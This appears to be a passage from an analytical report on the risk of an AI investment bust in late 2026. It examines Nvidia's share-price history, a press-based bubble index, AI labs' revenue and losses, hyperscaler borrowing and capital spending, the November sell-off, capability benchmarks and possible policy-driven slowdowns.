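Sources count Nvidia's falls differently. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia's Stock Plunged 90% Twice Before Becoming Most Valuable Company* (2026) rounds the 2007–08 fall up to 90% and lists a separate fall of 66% in 2002 and 2003. That loss is part of the 2002 collapse, because the shares had not yet regained their peak. Global Markets Investor's *NVIDIA shares have dropped over 16% in just 3 days* gives 69% for 2021–22, which matches the fall between intraday high and low prices rather than closing prices. The first two falls count separately because Nvidia set new records in 2001, but treating 2000–02 as a single slump would reduce the total to four.

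Five falls in 24 years give a rate of about 21% a year, and four give about 17%. Another fall might soon be added to the count, because Nvidia was about 48% below its peak in late November 2026, according to *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 中财网.

Nvidia has changed a great deal over the period this rate covers. For most of those years it sold mainly graphics chips for games, and none of the five falls began with disappointment about AI. Nvidia also survived, while most companies whose shares lose 90% never recover, as 24/7 Wall St. points out.

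None of these falls brought on an AI winter. Private investment in AI dropped by about a quarter in 2022, according to Stanford University's AI Index, but OpenAI released ChatGPT within weeks of the October low in Nvidia's share price. Cambridge Judge Business School notes that the shares then rose 16-fold in three years. Counting the 2022 fall as a burst would place one just before the biggest boom in the field's history.

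### Language models reading *The Economist*

*Business journalists and bubbles* (Roush, 2026) attributes the 97% estimate to the economists Marco Grotteria of London Business School and Afonso Monteiro and Constantine Yannelis of the University of Cambridge. In *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse*, Grotteria and Othen (2026) presented the findings to business leaders and urged them to prepare for a crash.

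According to Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026), a Swedish news report, the archive of *The Economist* runs from 1843 to 2013, so the index's reading for September 2026 must come from later articles. The economists compared their index with 22 known bubbles in ten countries, including the railway mania of the 1840s and the housing boom before 2008. According to 中财网, the index detected the signal in 74% of bubble periods and reduced the error in forecasts of the Nasdaq's return over the next 12 months by 11%. That gain is modest, since it would reduce an error of 25 percentage points to about 22.

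The economists also measured how much the press overstates the risk of a crash. On average, the articles implied a 20% chance of a major crash within six months, but such crashes followed only 5.7% of the time. Roush adds that over 170 years the implied risk never fell below 12%, which is still about twice the actual average. The economists therefore ask whether the warnings are unusually strong for the magazine. Grotteria, whom Wilkins quotes, argues that they were in late 2026.

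Still, a crash need not be close. The usual risk of a crash is 5.7% in six months, or about 11% a year. If a bubble tripled the six-month risk, it would be only about 17%.

The 97% figure overstates how certain it is that a bubble even exists. The Intellectualist reports that the study's two other statistical methods put the chance at about 40%. The 74% success rate also means little without the rate of false alarms. Suppose markets are in a bubble 10% of the time. If the index gives a false alarm in 10% of normal months, a warning means a 45% chance of a bubble. If it gives one in only 1% of normal months, the chance is 89%.

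There are two more reasons for caution. Booms usually get onto lists of known bubbles because they crashed, so the test may leave out equally wild booms that ended quietly. Language models were also trained on text about how the dot-com boom ended, which could lead them to rate articles from 1999 as more alarming than they seemed at the time and make the index's record look better than it should.

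Bybee (2023) offers some independent support. It used language models to analyze 120 years of news and found that, after sharp price rises, the industries most exposed to swings in economic sentiment were more likely to crash. The Evidence-Based Investor, a blog about academic finance, claims instead that the press almost never warns of bubbles. *The Economist* may be gloomier than most of the press, which would make it a poor sample of financial journalism but wouldn't necessarily invalidate comparisons with its own past coverage.

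Investors who recognise a bubble may keep buying. The Evidence-Based Investor cites a 2004 paper by Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel on hedge funds that bought overvalued technology shares during the dot-com boom. The blog says most of the funds failed to get out in time, but Brunnermeier and Nagel found that the funds sold many of the shares before prices fell. Heavy buying by professionals is therefore weak evidence that prices are fair.

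### How much a few precedents can show

GMO (2026), an investment firm, argues that railways, electricity, radio and the internet all went through euphoria, over-investment and then a severe market decline, and that AI is following the same path. A simple rule for estimating probabilities from small samples adds one to the number of crashes and two to the number of cases, so four crashes in four cases give a 5/6, or 83%, chance that the next boom ends in a crash. But GMO chose inventions famous for their bubbles. Adding four important inventions that spread without a crash would lower the estimate to 5/10, or 50%. Neither figure indicates when a crash would happen.

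People who forecast crashes can get the timing badly wrong. Fortune (2023) reported that GMO co-founder Jeremy Grantham put the chance of a stock-market crash at 70%, down from 85%, and compared the danger to 1929 and 2000. US shares then set records in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The financial historian Quinn (2021) argues that investors can learn from the past which warning signs to look for, but not what prices will do next.

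Small samples leave the yearly rates uncertain too. If Nvidia's big falls happen at random, five in 24 years is consistent, at 95% confidence, with anything from one every 15 years to one every two years. There have been only two AI winters in the 70 years since the field's founding conference in 1956. That suggests about an 18% chance of another starting within any seven years, but the same method gives a range from 2% to 51%. Grunewald's forecast of 5% by 2030 falls inside that range, but so would a forecast of 50%.

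## How would an AI bust unfold, and how much of it has happened?

An AI bust would probably start with disappointing revenue. AI companies have committed to years of spending, and if customers pay too little to cover it, lenders demand higher interest and shareholders sell. Hyperscalers then cut capital spending, chip makers lose orders, and AI labs can't raise the money to train their next models. Share prices may fall long before orders do, because investors sell as soon as they expect a cut. A collapse in a chip maker's shares can also hurt its customers, because it leaves the chip maker with less money to invest in them.

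### Revenue and losses

Anthropic came close to covering its costs in the third quarter of 2026. It had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion in revenue a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares.

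OpenAI is much further from breaking even. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the same quarter, or about $2.09 of spending per dollar of revenue. Adjusted figures usually leave out some costs, so OpenAI probably spends even more than that per dollar of revenue.

Anthropic's main risk is its roughly $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% the quarter before. If it kept growing by 47% a quarter, Anthropic would take in $895 billion in just under two years. At 10% a quarter, that would take more than four and a half years, and the revenue would also have to cover other expenses.

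OpenAI's growth seems to have stopped, at least briefly. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that its annualised revenue (the current pace extended over a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal target for the fourth quarter. Two flat months don't prove that demand for AI has peaked, because customers may have moved to Anthropic or another rival. But OpenAI's suppliers have built for its growth, so they would suffer if it stalled, even if the rest of the industry kept growing.

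### Debt and circular deals

Much of the hyperscalers' new borrowing in 2026 came from the bond market, where Alphabet sold a 100-year bond. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). Some hyperscalers also borrow through special-purpose vehicles, which are separate companies that take on the debt and build a data centre for the hyperscaler to rent. The hyperscaler still has to pay the rent, but the debt may not appear on its balance sheet.

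The Bank of England warned in November that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", so trouble in one place was more likely to spread. In circular financing, a supplier invests in, lends to or provides guarantees for its own customers. In September 2025, for example, Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would fill new data centres with Nvidia's chips. Both companies gain if OpenAI's own customers eventually pay enough, but otherwise Nvidia loses an order and much of its investment at the same time, as Lucent did with Winstar.

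Guarantees are harder to see than loans because they cost the supplier nothing until a customer fails. Investors began to worry about them in November, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly lost his job. 凤凰网's *纳指100逼近熊市，8.5万亿美元灰飞烟灭* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, reports that they asked how new leaders would handle Nvidia's network of investments and guarantees, worth billions of dollars.

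Lenders have shown the most doubt about Oracle, a software and cloud company with a $300 billion contract to supply OpenAI. On 8 October 2026, the price of a five-year credit default swap on Oracle, which insures a lender against default, closed at a record 261 basis points. That means paying 2.61% of the insured debt each year. If lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, a common assumption, the insurance breaks even at:

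yearly default risk = 2.61% / (1 − 0.40) = 4.35%

Over five years, that compounds to about 20%. The true risk is probably lower, because insurance sellers charge extra to make a profit. Still, Oracle was already trying to delay some payments. In September it sent the developer of a New Mexico data centre a force majeure notice, claiming that events outside its control excused it from its obligations. By 4 December Oracle's shares were at their lowest in more than three years.

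The hyperscalers are in a much stronger position. An extra percentage point of interest on $300 billion of bonds costs $3 billion a year, which is small compared with their capex. The volume of bonds shows that lenders were still willing to finance the strongest borrowers, although credit has become expensive for the weakest large one.

### Capex and the shortage of computing power

In February 2026, Amazon planned to spend about $200 billion that year, Alphabet $175–185 billion and Meta $115–135 billion. Microsoft, whose financial year ends in June, had spent almost $35 billion in the quarter to September 2025. If Microsoft kept to that pace, the four companies would spend about $650 billion in 2026. They usually give fuller budgets for the year ahead with their results in late January and early February, so the results in early 2027 will be an important test of whether the boom continues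 that year.

AI spending had pushed cash flow below zero at Alphabet, Meta and Amazon by the third quarter, according to 凤凰网. This presumably means free cash flow, the cash a business generates minus its capital spending. A company can have negative free cash flow while reporting record profits. Suppose it takes in $100 billion from its operations and spends $110 billion on chips that last five years. Its free cash flow is negative $10 billion, but it deducts only $22 billion of the chip spending from that year's profit. The other $88 billion will reduce profits over the next four years, whether or not the chips earn anything.

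Negative cash flow is a sign of very high spending, so it is evidence that companies have not yet cut capex. But it makes a later cut more likely, because a company that needs outside money to keep building can continue only if lenders and shareholders agree.

By October 2026, demand for computing power exceeded supply and the price of capacity was rising, which gave the hyperscalers a reason to keep building. Dot-com carriers, by contrast, had most of their new fibre sitting unused. But a shortage at current prices doesn't show that buyers can pay for computing power from their earnings. OpenAI spends about two dollars for each dollar it takes in, so some of the demand exists only because investors cover the difference.

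Chip sales had not fallen either. Radar Digital's *Nasdaq falls 5.3% and Nvidia plunges 14% after news about SEC* (2026) gives Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue as a record $115.8 billion. About 93% of it came from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That is about $108 billion, compared with $89 billion in the results from August. But customers order chips months in advance, so these sales reflect their confidence during the spring and summer more than in November.

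### From DeepSeek to the November sell-off

Share prices have fallen sharply several times without a fall in chip sales.

| Market | Fall | Period | Main reasons reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 17% | One day in January 2025 | DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, matched much more expensive models |
| KOSPI, South Korea's main index | 44% | 40 days in June and July 2026 | Doubts about returns on AI spending and about demand for memory chips |
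| STAR50, an index of Chinese technology shares | 40% | July to October 2026 | Limits on exports, weak demand |
| Nasdaq 100 | About 20% at the lowest point | October and November 2026 | AI costs, trouble at Nvidia, inflation |
| Nvidia | 47.5% | 6 October to 20 November 2026 | The same, plus an accounting inquiry |

DeepSeek's success wiped about $600 billion off Nvidia's value in a day, because investors feared that cheap models would need fewer chips. Nvidia's sales grew anyway, and by October 2025 the company was worth $5 trillion. The Korean crash, which includes the 33% fall in July, was deeper and lasted longer. It was mainly a collapse in the shares of Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, which together made up more than half of the index. Several organisations called the fall in the STAR50 the bursting of China's AI bubble. Local bursts like these can happen while American shares set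 records, as the Nasdaq 100 did in early October.

That index then fell nearly into a bear market, which by convention begins when an index closes at least 20% below its peak. EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (2026) gives the peak as 31,361, which puts the threshold at about 25,089. *Charlie Bilello Flags the Nasdaq 100's First Bear Market Since April 2025* (Lange, 2026) reports that the index fell below the threshold during trading on 20 November but closed just above it. On 25 November the index fell 4.7%, again passing the threshold, then recovered to close only 0.6% down at 26,046.9, according to 中财网's *美国股市：逢低买盘助美股收窄跌幅 纳斯达克100指数短暂进入熊市* (2026). *Schlussglocke* (Götz, 2026) also reports that the index avoided a bear market. It ended the month at 27,065, nearly 14% below the peak.

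Nvidia fell much further, from a record close of $239.24 on 6 October to a low of $125.53 on 20 November, according to *Nvidia Jumped 31% Off Its Low When Jensen Huang Returned* (Phillips, 2026). A further drop of $6 would have halved the price and met one of Polymarket's six conditions. The shares jumped to $165.05 on the next trading day, but the rebound faded. *Nvidia-Aktie 43% unter Allzeithoch*, a German article from early December (2026), puts the shares 43% below an intraday high of $243.37, which implies a price of about $139.

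### AI worries and other causes

Some of the selling had little to do with whether AI makes money. In early November, Nvidia's shares had their worst five days since 2022. Ehsan (2026), in *Nvidia Just Had Its Worst 5 Days Since 2022*, attributes the fall to a board investigation of Jensen Huang, a report that chips worth billions of dollars had reached China, and high inflation. Huamani and Madhani (2026), in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, report that Huang had admitted an affair with a woman suspected of being a Chinese spy. On 20 November the shares fell 14% after Reuters reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, was examining possible accounting issues. Ma (2026), in *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe*, repeats Reuters' caution that an investigation isn't evidence of wrongdoing.

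The market's reaction to Huang's return on 23 November gives a rough idea of how much the scandal mattered. Nvidia rose 31% that day and the S&P 500 rose 4.5%, recovering nearly half of the previous week's losses. But Associated Press' *Stocks soar, Trump thrilled* (2026) notes that futures, contracts that track where the market will open, already pointed to a gain of more than 2% before the announcement, so part of the rebound may have had other causes. However, President Trump had publicly called for Huang's reinstatement the night before, so futures may already have reflected expectations of his return.

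Interest rates and politics also contributed. *Stocks tumble as AI sell-off deepens, Fed's preferred inflation gauge rises* (Betz, 2026) links the fall on 25 November to inflation data and new tariff proposals as well as to AI. Voters in the November midterm elections had elected several candidates who opposed new data centres.

These explanations leave much of the fall unexplained. Nvidia's price at the end of October was about $205, judging by the monthly change in Morningstar's *Nvidia on Track for Lowest Close Since July 2025* (2026), so about 30% of the eventual fall came before November's bad news. 凤凰网 also attributes only about 23% of the Nasdaq 100's decline to Nvidia, and more than 60% to six chip companies, including Nvidia. The other five, among them Micron and AMD, had not lost a chief executive. The main problem they shared was the risk that customers would buy fewer chips.

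The clearest AI sell-off came on 4 December, after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was missing its targets. The technology sector lost more than 3.8%, even though yields on US government bonds fell that day, which would normally help technology shares. Most shares outside technology held up better. Nvidia fell 7.81%, partly because of news that it would file its quarterly accounts late. Other AI shares fell without that problem. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reports that Broadcom was down 8.1% and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, was down 12% shortly before the close. In Tokyo, SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a gain of 15% to a loss of 7% within the day.

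Even so, the market was above its November low. The Nasdaq Composite closed at 24,186.78 on 4 December, about 7% higher than on 20 November. Nvidia's history is a reason not to assume that the worst is over. Phillips counts nine earlier declines of at least 30%, and in six of them the stock fell to a new low after its first 30% rebound. The smallest of those further falls was 33%. A fall of that size from $165.05 would take the price to about $111, less than half the record. However, three of the six declines happened in 2000 and 2001, so those three are not independent of one another.

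### Better models and weaker finances

Tests show no sign of a stall in AI capabilities, which would be an obvious cause of a bust. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that horizons rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours by November 2026, on new and harder tasks. They were doubling about every 3.6 months.

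Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, rose even faster. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% on the standard setup, according to two posts by Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. GPT-6.2 reached 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

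Neither test addresses Eden's old complaint about reliability. METR's measure uses a 50% success rate, and a bank can't run its payments on a system that fails half the time. Models could complete longer and longer tasks at that rate and still be too unreliable for the most valuable work, which would disappoint investors even though progress hadn't stalled.

AI capability can improve without revenue growing. GPT-6.2 earned the first perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in the same month that OpenAI's revenue was flat, and Xinhua links the company's missed target to a muted response to the model.

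Cheap competitors can widen this gap. Suppose a laboratory spends $6 billion to train a model that earns $1 billion a month after running costs, so it needs six months to recover its money. If a rival gives away an equally good model after four months and the price collapses, the laboratory loses $2 billion, even though its model was the best in the world when it came out. Faster progress makes the problem worse if it also shortens each lead. Chinese developers already release models that anyone can download, only some months behind the best American ones. Lower prices benefit customers but may not benefit the companies that paid for the research.

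Debt can cause a bust in much the same way. A $10 billion data centre that is built entirely with borrowed money and earns 7% a year makes $100 million a year after interest if the loan's interest rate is 6%, and loses $100 million if the rate is 8%. Better models help the owner only if they raise the rent. In early December, traders saw a 95% chance that the US Federal Reserve would raise interest rates within days, and expected two more increases in 2027.

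The laboratories would be the last to feel a shortage of money, because their chips are already in place. At its third-quarter pace, OpenAI needs more than $40 billion a year from investors and lenders. Anthropic has sold shares to the public at $83 each, but the price fell below that for the first time on 24 November. Raising $10 billion would require issuing about 120 million shares at $83, or 167 million at $60. If investors refused to provide any more money, training would slow, and the bust itself might cause capability to stall.

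### A slowdown by policy

Governments could also cut investment through regulation, even while the technology was working well. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterms. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) argues that AI decided few votes outside some local races, but that strong AI legislation has become much more likely. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development altogether. To become law, it would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026) quotes Trump as saying in November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

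Local limits on data centres are a more immediate threat to investment, because states and counties can refuse building permits without the president's consent. Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centres for OpenAI, has already met growing resistance from residents.

Some AI leaders want a milder slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he proposes that laboratories wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Such a wait would delay some revenue but seems unlikely to halve investment by itself.

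Companies might also decide not to sell their strongest models. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer think the strongest can be safely released. An unreleased model costs just as much to train but brings in no subscription revenue. It may speed up research, but lenders would have to wait longer to be repaid.

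A slowdown caused by policy would affect AI companies differently from a collapse in demand. Limits on new data centres would reduce Nvidia's sales, but they would also make existing chips scarcer. Companies that already owned data centres could charge more, and rental prices for Nvidia's H100 chips might rise even if total investment fell by half.
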